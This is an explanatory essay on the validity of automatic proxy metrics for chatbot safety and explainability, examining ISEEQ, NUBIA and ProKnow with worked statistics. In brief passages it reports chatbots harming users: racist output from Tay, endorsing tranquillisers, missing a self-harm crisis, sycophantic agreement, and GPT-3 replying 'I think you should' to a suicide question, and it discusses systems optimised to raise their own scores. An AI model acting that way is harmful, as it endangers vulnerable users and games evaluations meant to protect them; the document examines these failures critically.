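# Validity of automatic proxy metrics for safety and explainability in dialogue systems

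## What a proxy metric is and what would make it valid

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with a person in ordinary language. Its developers often want to show that it is safe and that its users can understand and check the reasons behind its answers, but they frequently report a proxy metric instead. A proxy metric is a score that another program computes from the text of a conversation, such as how closely a reply resembles a reference answer or how well it follows from what the user has just written. Whether such a score can stand in for safety or explainability is a question about measurement, and psychologists and educational testers were debating similar questions long before chatbots were common.

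One reason to use a proxy is that having people judge conversations is expensive. Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the explainability and safety of conversational agents*, give this as the reason for the move to automatic similarity scores. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, give the same reason for text-generating systems in general, since trained experts are hard to employ on a large scale. Human review is even more expensive when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives one in every 1,000 conversations. A clinician who reads 300 conversations picked at random has about a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and would have to read about 3,000 to be 95% sure of seeing one, while a program can score all of them overnight.

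Safety would be hard to measure even if expert judgement were free, because it is a construct, an abstraction that researchers cannot observe and have to infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) contrasts constructs such as socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness with a person's height, which can be measured with a ruler. The simplest way to measure socioeconomic status is to use income as a proxy, which assumes both that income reflects status and that income has been measured correctly. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured income over a rolling one-month window, so a claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month. Correcting the window would fix this error but would not show whether income is a good proxy for status.

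Researchers check a proxy against more direct evidence, called the criterion. For a chatbot, the criterion might be clinicians' ratings of the same replies or users' later outcomes. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, use the word only for things that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. With safety, directness is a matter of degree. A clinician's rating is a more direct measure of safety than a word count, but it is still a judgement, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that commonly used labels may never have been properly validated themselves.

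### What "safe" and "explainable" can mean

Papers on chatbots use "safety" for at least four kinds of failure. The first is offensive text. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Tay, which began producing racist text after learning from the internet. The second is dangerous advice, as when a pregnant woman with a history of panic attacks asks about tranquillisers and the chatbot answers that taking them is a step in the right direction. The third is missing a crisis. Replika, a companion chatbot that then ran on the language model GPT-3, suggested meditation to a user who was expressing self-harm tendencies. Sarkar and colleagues also warn of systems that agree with whatever the user says, even about self-harm. The fourth is harm that builds up over weeks, for example when a user comes to rely on the chatbot in place of a doctor, or when the chatbot gradually reinforces a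 false belief.

These harms call for different evidence. A list of forbidden words may catch slurs, but it can miss bad advice about a drug because the advice may be polite. A reply that misses a crisis is harmful because of what it leaves out. When harm accumulates over several replies, each may look harmless by itself, so even an accurate score computed one reply at a time cannot detect the harm.

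"Explainability" is just as loose a term. Sarkar and colleagues focus on user-level explainability, which they describe as a system's ability to explain a decision on request, in a way that helps users follow its logic and trace it to real-world entities and definitions. A chatbot that asks about sleep and can point to the matching item in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, would be partly explainable in this sense. They distinguish this from techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which attribute a model's output to parts of its input and mostly serve engineers.

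An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds convincing to people. It can have either property without the other. Suppose a chatbot sends users to a doctor whenever the word "chest" occurs, but tells them that it weighed their age and symptoms. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Asking readers whether they find it convincing can't reveal the problem. Evaluators have to experiment on the system, for instance by changing the stated age and seeing whether the advice changes.

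### The programs that compute the scores

Older similarity scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, devised for machine translation and summarisation, measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. Similarity models such as BERTScore instead turn words into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar uses, and score two texts by how close their vectors are. A paraphrase can therefore score well even if it shares almost no words with the reference. A semantic relations score is of this second type. Its weakness for safety purposes is that it tends to rate sentences with similar wording and subject matter as similar even when they give opposite advice. For example, "You can take these two tablets together" and "You cannot take these two tablets together" share six of their seven words.

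An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and returns separate probabilities that the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "I take a tranquilliser every night" entails "I take medication", contradicts "I take no medication", and neither entails nor contradicts "I am over sixty". The model learns these distinctions from many pairs that people have labelled. A logical coherence score usually takes the probability of entailment between an earlier text and a later utterance, such as the user's description of a problem and the chatbot's next question, and averages it over many pairs. Sarkar and colleagues name logical coherence and semantic relations as proxy measures for safety and user-level explainability, a proposal that goes back to work on question-asking assistants. But the classifier only detects a relation between two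 texts, so a reply that follows from a user's false belief can score well despite being wrong, and a sound medical warning may score poorly because it doesn't follow from anything the user wrote.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to rate another system's output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the variants. The judge may rate one reply at a time, choose between two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer, and it may return a score, a label, an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Developers can also give it a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points, and have it mark the reply item by item. A judge can therefore be told to rate safety specifically, which a similarity model cannot do. However, the paper cites experiments in which models applied their own interpretation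 of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions, and confused fluency with relevance.

The instructions given to automatic judges can also differ from those given to human raters. In SummEval, a summarisation benchmark that many researchers use to validate judges, human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries side by side. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested judges against those ratings. Between them, the papers used scales running to 3, 5, 10 and 100, and none had the judge compare five summaries side by side. One paper gave no definition of fluency, and another called the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

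### From a word to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level scheme from political science to show where a measurement can differ from the concept it is meant to capture. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word like "safety". Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the word to things they can observe. They then build instruments (annotator guidelines, classifiers, rules for combining scores) and apply them to data to get measurements.

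Their worked example measures text that demeans social groups. They choose some groups (women, people over 40, and people with disabilities) and take a list of patterns from linguistics research, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The measurement is the total number of times these patterns occur in a system's outputs. Because the definition is separate from the code, people who couldn't audit a classifier can still dispute it. A colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs, and someone with a disability might object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

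According to Wallach and colleagues, developers of machine-learning systems often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes it hard to know what the resulting number measures. This is tempting with chatbots because the instruments already exist. A developer who wants to report safety and already has an entailment model can produce a score within hours, without specifying which of the four failures it concerns.

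### Validity belongs to a use

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the common rulebook for testers in the United States, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It comes from the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Under this definition, a metric can only be valid for a particular interpretation and use. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a coherence score might be good evidence that a chatbot stays on topic but no evidence that it is safe.

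The further a claim goes beyond what a score measures, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Concluding that it reasons like a human expert takes much more evidence than concluding that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra. The same holds for a program that finds no slur from a fixed list in 10,000 replies. The claim "These replies contain none of these slurs" restates what the program measured. "Clinicians would pass these replies" is about something else that can be measured, so it needs evidence that the slur count predicts clinicians' verdicts. "This chatbot is safe for people with depression" needs far more evidence because it is about a construct.

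Content evidence is about whether the score covers every important part of the construct and nothing outside it. A slur list fails this test as a measure of safety because it covers only part of one of the four kinds of failure. Subject experts can often see such a gap without collecting data.

Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with measures of different constructs. Wallach and colleagues would check whether their count of demeaning text agrees with a classifier trained on the same patterns. They would also compare the count with scores for hostility and negative sentiment. These should be somewhat related to the count, but if they nearly match it, the count is probably picking up general unpleasantness. Xiao and colleagues recommend presenting these comparisons in a table of several qualities, each measured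 by several methods. If one judge's scores for safety and helpfulness correlate more strongly than two judges' scores for safety, the scores reflect the judge more than they reflect safety. Published papers on proxies tend to report only convergent evidence. That evidence also depends on the other measure being sound, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in text generation that found inconsistent definitions and vague instructions to raters.

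Criterion evidence is agreement between a metric and a standard that is already trusted. It is called concurrent when both measurements come from the same time, as when clinicians rate the replies that the metric scored, and predictive when the score forecasts a later outcome, such as harm to users. For a claim about safety, predictive evidence is the most valuable kind and the hardest to get. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to another area of AI safety, omits criterion validity on the grounds that no gold-standard measure exists for its constructs.

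Most schemes add external validity, which concerns whether a result holds in other settings, and consequential validity, which concerns how using the measurement affects people. For example, a filter built on the count of demeaning text could suppress replies that disabled users had requested when writing about their own lives. Using a score can also make it less valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark and safety scores as proxies that can improve under optimisation while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Earlier evidence that a coherence score is valid may therefore no longer apply once developers train a chatbot to raise that score.

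Theorists still disagree about what validity is. Shepard (2016) defends the rulebook's definition because it makes interpretation and use a single idea. Critics reply that what a score means and whether anyone should act on it are separate questions. Others, whom Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow, would accept a test that reliably predicts an outcome even if nobody can define what it measures. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for Cronbach and Meehl's original idea, that a construct gets its meaning from its expected relations with other constructs and with observations, and concedes that building this network of relations is the main difficulty. If a coherence score turned out to forecast harm, the predictive school would use it as an alarm straight away, while Cronbach and Meehl would want to know how coherence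 and harm are connected. Both approaches require comparing the score with something outside itself.

### Measuring agreement

The usual comparison is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses their ranks. Neither is affected by a constant gap between the two sets. A metric that rates every reply two points safer than clinicians do has a correlation of 1 with them, but would still let bad replies past any fixed threshold.

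The choice of what to correlate also matters. In the invented figures below, a metric and a panel of clinicians each score three replies from three chatbots for safety, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Chatbot | Metric | Clinicians | Mean of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 and 4 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 and 6 |

The system-level correlation, which compares the chatbots' averages, is 1. Within each chatbot, the correlation is −1, meaning the metric ranks the replies in exactly the wrong order. Pooling all nine replies gives an item-level correlation of 0.6, which is respectable but hides this reversal. Such a metric could help a hospital choose among the three chatbots, but if the hospital then used it to filter the chosen chatbot's replies, it would block the best replies and let the worst ones through.

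When the ratings are labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the plain percentage of agreement misleads if one label is rare. Suppose clinicians call 10 of 100 responses unsafe and the metric labels all 100 safe. They agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from how often each side uses each label. Here it is 0.9 × 1 for "safe" plus 0.1 × 0 for "unsafe", or 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. The metric has caught none of the unsafe responses. A metric that flags 10 responses, 5 of them correctly, also has 90% agreement, but chance agreement falls to 0.82 and kappa rises to 0.44. This metric still misses half the unsafe responses, so a safety study should report the share caught as well as kappa. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the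 intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or random error.

Raters who disagree among themselves put a ceiling on what any metric can achieve. Classical test theory, which Xiao and colleagues apply to text metrics, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the observed variation that is due to the true scores. Random errors in two sets of scores leave their covariance alone but inflate the spread of each, and so:

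observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of raters)

If a metric has a reliability of 0.9 and the clinicians' ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the metric would correlate with those ratings at only √0.54, or about 0.73, even if it tracked the clinicians' true scores perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.82. Averaging the ratings of three such clinicians would raise the reliability of the ratings to about 0.82 and the highest possible observed correlation to about 0.86. This matters in practice for mental-health conversations because clinicians often disagree about which replies are safe.

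The formula assumes that the errors on the two sides are independent, and it can make a metric look better than it is if a researcher uses it to explain away a poor result. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which uncertain human labels made the correlation with an automatic metric look too high rather than too low. High reliability also does not protect against systematic error. A program like ROUGE always gives the same text the same score, but it can be wrong in the same way each time. Judges can give the same text different scores, and Xiao and colleagues advise scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends the concern to pipelines in which one automatic stage feeds the next, and models the failures as compounding from stage to stage.

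### How often developers give the evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often papers on language-model benchmarks give evidence of validity. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 by keyword, with a language model and by hand, and 29 experts coded the 445 benchmark papers that remained. Of these, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, a generous count because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer compared the benchmark with something outside it: 35.2% with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, 32.4% with human performance and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

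Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness", an example Bean and colleagues give. Language-model judges scored at least part of the benchmark in 17.1% of the papers, and human raters did so in 13.0%. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It covers tests of what models can do, and dialogue safety is only a small part of it, so the percentages are more a guide to habits in the field than an estimate for chatbots.

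The coding itself had limited reliability. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa. This variant of kappa sets chance agreement by the number of available answers, regardless of how often each reviewer chose them. The choice of variant can change the score greatly. With two labels, the Brennan–Prediger variant sets chance agreement at 0.5, and the metric that labelled all 100 responses safe would score 0.8 instead of 0.

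## Coherence and similarity scores in a question-asking assistant: ISEEQ

The use of coherence as a proxy for safety goes back to a machine translation metric that researchers built in 2020 from models that compare the meanings of two sentences. A second group used the same kinds of model to score a virtual assistant's follow-up questions, and Sarkar and colleagues then proposed those scores as proxies for safety and user-level explainability. The models stayed much the same, but the texts they compared and the conclusions people drew from the scores changed.

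### A metric for translations

Kane, Kocyigit and colleagues (2020) designed *NUBIA* as a replacement for BLEU and ROUGE that measures more than shared words. It compares a candidate sentence, such as a machine translation, with a human-written reference. A similarity model rates how close the two are in meaning, from 0 to 5, and an entailment model supplies its three probabilities. The language model GPT-2 then measures the perplexity of each sentence, which is high when the wording is unlikely, so it serves as a rough check on fluency. A small neural network trained on thousands of human-rated translations combines these six numbers into one score. This score is divided by the score the candidate would get against itself, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1.

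Entailment has an obvious use here, since a similarity model may overlook a missing "not" in a translation.

Kane and colleagues tested NUBIA on 3,920 translations into English, each rated from 0 to 100 by at least 15 people. Its scores had a correlation of 0.777 with the ratings, compared with 0.768 for BERTScore and 0.484 for BLEU. On a later set of translations, which tested whether metrics ranked pairs of translations as people did, NUBIA did slightly worse than BERTScore. It also did a little better than older metrics on 5,822 image captions rated by experts.

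This is good item-level evidence that NUBIA measures translation quality. The evidence for its entailment model is thinner. When Kane and colleagues left out parts of the metric, similarity and fluency together reached a correlation of 0.764, so entailment added only 0.013. Entailment alone reached 0.623. NUBIA also gave high scores to some sentences that people had rated poorly. Kane and colleagues did not think this would matter much for translation, but it is the worst kind of error for a safety metric because it lets bad replies through. They did not test NUBIA on conversations, and they listed a coherence score for longer texts as a future addition.

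### How ISEEQ asks and scores questions

ISEEQ responds to a short query with a list of questions. If a user types "Bothered by feeling down or depressed", it might ask how often they feel that way and how long they have struggled with depression. Gaur, Gunaratna and colleagues (2021) suggested that such a system could help clinicians screen patients, although most of their data came from news and encyclopaedia articles.

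The system first looks up the main terms of the query in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and adds related terms. It then retrieves passages that match the expanded query, and a language model writes questions based on them. Training rewards the model when its questions resemble human-written ones in wording and meaning.

Gaur and colleagues wanted the questions to have "conceptual flow", meaning that each should lead naturally to the next. For example, they thought a question about how often someone feels depressed should come before one about the reason. They therefore built a second version of ISEEQ with an entailment constraint. An entailment model checks whether each generated question entails the next. If it labels the pair as entailment, the program reduces the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, by the probability of that label. Otherwise, the program uses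 a different formula for the loss.

To measure conceptual flow, they defined two scores, both of which compare the generated questions with the human-written reference questions for the same query. The semantic relations score pairs the generated questions with the reference questions and has a similarity model rate each pair. The logical coherence score has an entailment model label the pairs and counts how many get the label "entailment":

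logical coherence = pairs labelled "entailment" / all pairs

If the system generates four questions and the reference list has five, there are 20 pairs. If the model labels six of them "entailment", the coherence score is 30%. NUBIA used the three probabilities as inputs to a larger score, whereas ISEEQ keeps only the most probable label for each pair and reports the percentage labeled "entailment" as a standalone score.

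The "coherence" score is closer to a measure of resemblance to a reference list than of how well the questions fit together, because it never compares one generated question with another. If it covers every possible pairing, as the description implies, shuffling the questions would not change it, so it would not reflect the improvement in the depression example, where only the order changes.

The table shows the coherence scores on three sets of test queries. The best baseline is T5, a general language model that Gaur and colleagues trained further on a dataset of rewritten questions and supplied with the same ConceptNet facts.

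| System | QADiscourse | QAMR | Facebook Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 18.3% | 24.3% | 68.2% |
| ISEEQ without entailment constraint | 22.0% | 34.7% | 71.8% |
| ISEEQ with entailment constraint | 25.7% | 37.0% | 79.4% |

ISEEQ also led on semantic relations, with 0.27 against 0.21 on QADiscourse, 0.68 against 0.61 on QAMR and 0.78 against 0.70 on Facebook Curiosity.

Part of this lead comes from training the system with the same kind of model that scores it. The entailment constraint accounts for 3.7 of the 7.4 points by which ISEEQ beats the baseline on QADiscourse, and for 7.6 of the 11.2 points on Facebook Curiosity. Some of that gain could come from learning phrasings that entailment models tend to label favourably, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because the training compares neighbouring questions while the score compares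 generated questions with references, and other metrics improved too. BLEURT, a similarity metric not used in training, rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on QADiscourse.

A bigger problem is that the score depends far more on the dataset than on the system. The weakest version of ISEEQ on Facebook Curiosity scores almost three times as high as the strongest on QADiscourse. Gaur and colleagues note that the Facebook questions, which are about places, are less varied than those in the other two datasets. The Facebook test set also has only about eight questions per query, compared with 25 in QADiscourse. If the program does pair every question with every other, even a perfect copy of eight unrelated questions would score only 12.5%, since each question would entail only its own copy. A score of 79.4% would then mean that the entailment model labels most questions about the same place as entailing one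 another. In any case, a developer can't use 70% or any other fixed score as the threshold for a coherent assistant, because the same system would pass on one dataset and fail on another.

On the QADiscourse queries, a version of ISEEQ trained on Facebook Curiosity unexpectedly had a higher coherence score (33.0%) than the version trained on QADiscourse itself (25.7%). Gaur and colleagues present this as a sign that the system transfers well between subjects. That may be right, since the Facebook set has 8,489 training queries and QADiscourse has 125. But training on less varied questions may also teach a system to ask generic questions that an entailment model easily matches with many references, and the coherence score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

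### Entailment between questions

Entailment holds between statements that can be true or false. Questions are neither, so it is unclear what an entailment model detects when it compares two of them. ISEEQ's entailment model was trained on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that mostly describe photographs, so its training did little to determine how it handles questions such as "How long have you felt depressed?"

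Under one common definition in linguistics, a question entails another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. For example, "On how many days last week did you feel depressed?" entails "Did you feel depressed last week?" An interviewer who asked them in that order would learn nothing from the second. If the model detected this relation, the entailment constraint would reward ISEEQ for asking questions the user had already answered.

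Judging by the human ratings below, ISEEQ's questions do not seem to have become more repetitive, so the model's labels probably reflect a looser connection between questions, such as a shared topic. Researchers could test this by having people label pairs of questions and comparing their labels with the model's. Until then, a coherence score of 25.7% has no clear meaning beyond the procedure that produced it.

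### What the raters judged

Gaur and colleagues also asked twelve people to rate questions for 30 queries, seven of them on mental health and three on general health. The 570 questions came from human writers, ISEEQ with the entailment constraint, and the best baseline, and the evaluators did not know which source each list came from. They rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the questions were diverse and not redundant, and that they were logically coherent and shared semantic relations.

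The mean rating for coherence was 3.84 for ISEEQ, 3.80 for the human-written questions and 3.50 for the baseline. The mean rating for diversity was 3.76 for both ISEEQ and the human-written questions, and 3.52 for the baseline. The differences from the baseline were statistically significant, but the difference between ISEEQ and the human-written questions was not.

The ratings support the claim that people prefer ISEEQ's questions to the baseline's, though the preference is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation on coherence. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats 960 ratings as independent, when they came from only 12 people who rated the same queries. ISEEQ also produced about seven questions per query and the baseline about four, so evaluators may simply have preferred longer lists.

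The study is weak evidence for the coherence score. Only ISEEQ and the baseline have both a score and a rating, because the score uses the human-written questions as its standard. ISEEQ does better on both measures, but two unrelated measures would put two systems in the same order half the time. A stronger test would correlate the coherence score of each list of questions with its mean rating, but Gaur and colleagues don't report this analysis. They also asked evaluators about coherence and semantic relations in a single statement, so the ratings can't show whether the two scores measure different things.

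Nobody in the study judged safety or explainability. An evaluator could give a list full marks on both statements even if the list included no question about suicide for a suicidal user.

### From coherence to safety

Sarkar and colleagues linked metrics like these to safety in their review of mental-health chatbots. They argued that chatbots should draw on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked medical facts, and that developers would then need new metrics, such as logical coherence and semantic relations. They cited ISEEQ in support. But the ISEEQ paper mentions safety only in a closing remark that, with suitable rewards, the system could learn to ask questions within safety constraints.

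An earlier version of the review, *Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues, 2023), went further and credited ISEEQ with showing that semantic relations help prevent hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, but ISEEQ's experiments did not measure hallucination. The published review makes a similar claim but cites different researchers for it.

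The review also changes what the scores compare. It describes logical coherence as a check on the relationship between the user's input and the follow-up questions, and semantic relations as the similarity between the user's query and the response, citing NUBIA for both. But NUBIA and ISEEQ both compare a sentence with a reference, so even strong evidence for either metric would not apply to the review's comparisons.

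The change matters because a human-written reference can bring some expert judgement into the score. Without one, the reply is scored against the user's message. Suppose a user writes, "Nothing will ever help me." The reply "No treatment is going to work for you" follows from this, while "Many people with depression get better with treatment" conflicts with it. An entailment model would probably score the first reply higher, which would reward the kind of agreement with users that Sarkar and colleagues warn against.

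However, a reference would not solve the problem of omissions. The ninth question of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks about thoughts of suicide or self-harm. If an assistant scored against the PHQ-9 paraphrases all nine questions and each paraphrase entails only its counterpart, 9 of the 81 pairs count as entailment, for a coherence score of 11.1%. If the assistant leaves out the question on suicide, 8 of 72 pairs count, and the score is still 11.1%.

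Coherence is no better justified as a measure of explainability. ISEEQ could let users trace its questions to their sources, since it stores the ConceptNet facts and the passages behind them. But the coherence score depends only on the wording of the questions, so a system that invented its questions without any source could score just as well.

The review does not treat coherence as a full substitute for a safety measure. Its list of metrics has a separate entry for safety, which refers to a score based on a list of clinical terms, and it says that logical coherence measures the use of medical knowledge and clinical procedure. It also reports no coherence scores for the 11 chatbots it compares, which it assesses using public user reviews and, for three of them, a survey of 40 people. The proposal is best read as a suggestion for future research, and the review offers no data showing that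 the proxies work.

### When a badly put question does harm

There is still a reasonable argument for the proposal, because a clinical interview depends on its questions. If an assistant jumps between topics, the patient may not know which symptom it is asking about, and a wrong answer can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A patient who answers "yes" to a question about both poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm may have meant only the sleep. In this setting, an incoherent question can be unsafe even if it is polite and medically accurate.

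*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports problems of this kind. Nineteen of the 30 participants completed a questionnaire. Some said the questions were jumbled or repetitive, and one wanted the assistant to break up questions that asked two or three things at once. Another did not know what "activities of daily living" meant. The assistant also ended seven interviews early because it misread something in the conversation as a request to stop.

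The researchers reviewed every transcript within 24 hours and found nothing that called for immediate clinical help, such as suicidal thoughts or a medical emergency. This shows that an interview can draw complaints about coherence and still pass the kind of safety check clinicians might ordinarily make. It does not refute the argument, because the check looked for emergencies, not for diagnoses distorted by confusing questions.

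The argument is strongest when the reference is a clinical questionnaire. Clinicians have already tested the PHQ-9, so there is some reason to trust a question that closely matches one of its items, and a user can trace the question to a known source. However, the PHQ-9 asks how often symptoms have occurred over the past two weeks. A paraphrase that omits this period would look very similar but could produce answers that no longer fit the scoring rules.

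Researchers could test the argument directly by taking recorded interviews, making some of the questions less coherent, and checking whether patients' answers become less accurate or clinicians' diagnoses get worse. If either happens, and the coherence score falls in the same interviews, that would be some evidence that the score can warn of one kind of harm. The score would still be little help in detecting dangerous advice or a missed crisis.

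### Later work

Later papers by members of the same group did not include this test. Raj, Roy and colleagues (2023) used NUBIA in *K-PERM* to evaluate a chatbot that answers questions about landmarks and adapts to the user's interests. They interpreted the semantic relations score as a sign that answers were relevant and coherent, and made no claim about safety. In a blind comparison of five systems on 90 queries, their chatbot came first on 54, but they did not report how the NUBIA scores related to those judgements. Their use of NUBIA is closer to its original purpose. *ASPIRO* (2023), a paper on turning structured data into sentences, likewise uses NUBIA to measure whether two texts are equivalent.

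Gaur and Sheth (2023), in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems*, returned to health and redefined coherence again, as how well a system's output fits the flow of concepts in knowledge graphs and in conversations. They no longer presented it as a measure of safety. They wrote that for critical uses such as health care, "safety metrics must be rooted in domain expertise", and they wanted experts to verify explanations as well. They also proposed penalising answers that contradict medical knowledge even when similarity scores rate them highly, which implies that a similar answer can be wrong.

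Gaur and Sheth did not follow this advice consistently in their own experiments. To compare the safety of seven language models on moral questions, they used the average sentiment of the responses, which measures how positive or negative the tone is. Cheerful encouragement to take more pills has a more positive tone than a blunt warning about an overdose. Gaur and Sheth left better quantitative measures of safety and user-level explainability to future research.

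By 2025, some of the group's work had moved closer to clinical criteria. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Diagnostic Assessments* (Roy, Surana et al., 2025) tested whether models could find signs of depression and anxiety in social media posts. GPT-4o first marked passages that matched items in the PHQ-9 and in the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety. Three clinicians then reviewed these annotations, and the ones they agreed with became the standard for the other models. The clinicians agreed fairly well (kappa was 0.74 for depression and 0.72 for anxiety). GPT-4o-mini reached an accuracy of 0.94 on the depression items.

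This criterion is much more relevant to health than a set of questions from Wikipedia. But the clinicians kept only the annotations they accepted, so the test leaves out the cases that GPT-4o got wrong, which may also be the hardest for other models. Roy and colleagues also studied posts rather than conversations, so their results cannot show whether an assistant asks safe questions.

Other researchers have tended to evaluate language and safety separately. *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (2024), a review, classifies BLEU and BERTScore as measures of language and lists coherence among the qualities that human raters judge. For *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (2024), researchers wrote 100 test questions with ideal responses and had five mental-health experts review chatbots' answers for safety. Their criteria included whether a chatbot followed practice guidelines,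 recognised health risks and responded consistently in critical situations.

*MIND* (2026) describes an assistant that asks psychiatric patients questions and suggests a diagnosis, much like the system ISEEQ's developers had imagined. Its developers report dialogue quality, diagnostic accuracy and safety separately. They tested safety on 200 short case descriptions and counted a response as safe only if it avoided presenting a diagnosis as certain, referred the patient to a clinician or crisis service when necessary, and did not offer a treatment plan without clinical oversight. They call this a preliminary check that cannot replace clinical validation. They also found that competing systems often traded diagnostic accuracy for more natural conversation, or the reverse, so a developer who compared only dialogue quality could have chosen a system that was worse at diagnosis.

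## A clinical word list as a safety score: ProKnow

The review by Sarkar and colleagues lists a safety score separately from coherence. Roy, Gaur and colleagues devised that score in *ProKnow* (2023) for a program that asks patients questions to help clinicians diagnose depression and anxiety. The score counts the terms in a question that are missing from a list of clinical words. By this measure, their method made questions 89% safer.

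ProKnow is short for "process knowledge", the ordered steps that clinicians follow in an interview. Roy and colleagues thought language models could not be trusted without this knowledge. They cite a trial by Nabla, a French health technology company, in which GPT-3 answered "I think you should" to the question "Should I kill myself?" A related study, *Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage* (2022), found that the language model T5 could handle single questions but was unsuitable for triage, where each question depends on the ones before it.

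### What the psychiatrists contributed

The data start from the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, which together have 16 items. For each item, students collected 120 related questions from the "People also ask" boxes of Google and Bing and kept about 40. One senior psychiatrist and two residents then judged which of the remaining 640 questions were relevant and in what order a clinician should ask them.

At first they did not agree well enough. The senior psychiatrist's kappa with each resident was about 0.72 on relevance, which was below the threshold that mental-health professionals had set. The senior psychiatrist then wrote guidelines based on the SCID, a structured interview for diagnosing mental disorders, and the students collected a better set of 640 questions. Agreement on relevance rose to about 0.81. Agreement on order, measured with a similar statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, rose from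 about 0.67 to 0.74. (A second version of the paper, by Roy, Rawte and colleagues (2023), mentions two senior psychiatrists instead of one.)

Each question in the final set has a tag and a rank. For the GAD-7 item on feeling nervous, the program should first ask whether the patient feels this way, then how often, what might be causing it, what remedies they have tried, and whether they have other symptoms. Psychiatrists approved the original questions, but a paraphrasing model generated most of the training data by expanding the set to 800,000 examples.

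### How the program chooses a question

A language model proposes candidates for the next question. The algorithm gives each candidate four scores and picks the one with the highest total:

1. The probability that the language model assigns to the question, given the previous one.
2. How well its tag and rank continue the psychiatrists' order.
3. Its similarity to concepts in a knowledge base of mental-health terms.
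4. A comparison with the "safety lexicon", a list of concepts that a clinician could relate to a mental-health condition.

The second score serves the same purpose as the entailment model in ISEEQ. Roy and colleagues tried an entailment model on their own data and found it "underwhelming and unstable", so they asked the psychiatrists for ranks. Gaur worked on both systems, so this is a fairly candid report that ISEEQ's approach to coherence did not work for clinical questions.

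ProKnow uses a lexicon built from the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 with clinicians' help. The published excerpt has 25 different entries, including "panic attacks", "on edge", "feeling blue", "hopelessness" and "nothing to live for".

The fourth step probably has the wrong sign. As printed, it favours the question with the *smallest* overlap with the lexicon, but the safety metric treats terms outside the lexicon as unsafe. A generator built from the printed algorithm would therefore avoid the vocabulary of the PHQ-9 and tend to get worse safety scores. Roy and colleagues explain elsewhere that the lexicon is meant to ensure that the questionnaires' terms appear in the questions, and their safety scores improved when they added it. The paper is also inconsistent about the lexicon's concepts, which the introduction defines as safe but another passage describes as unsafe.

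### The three metrics

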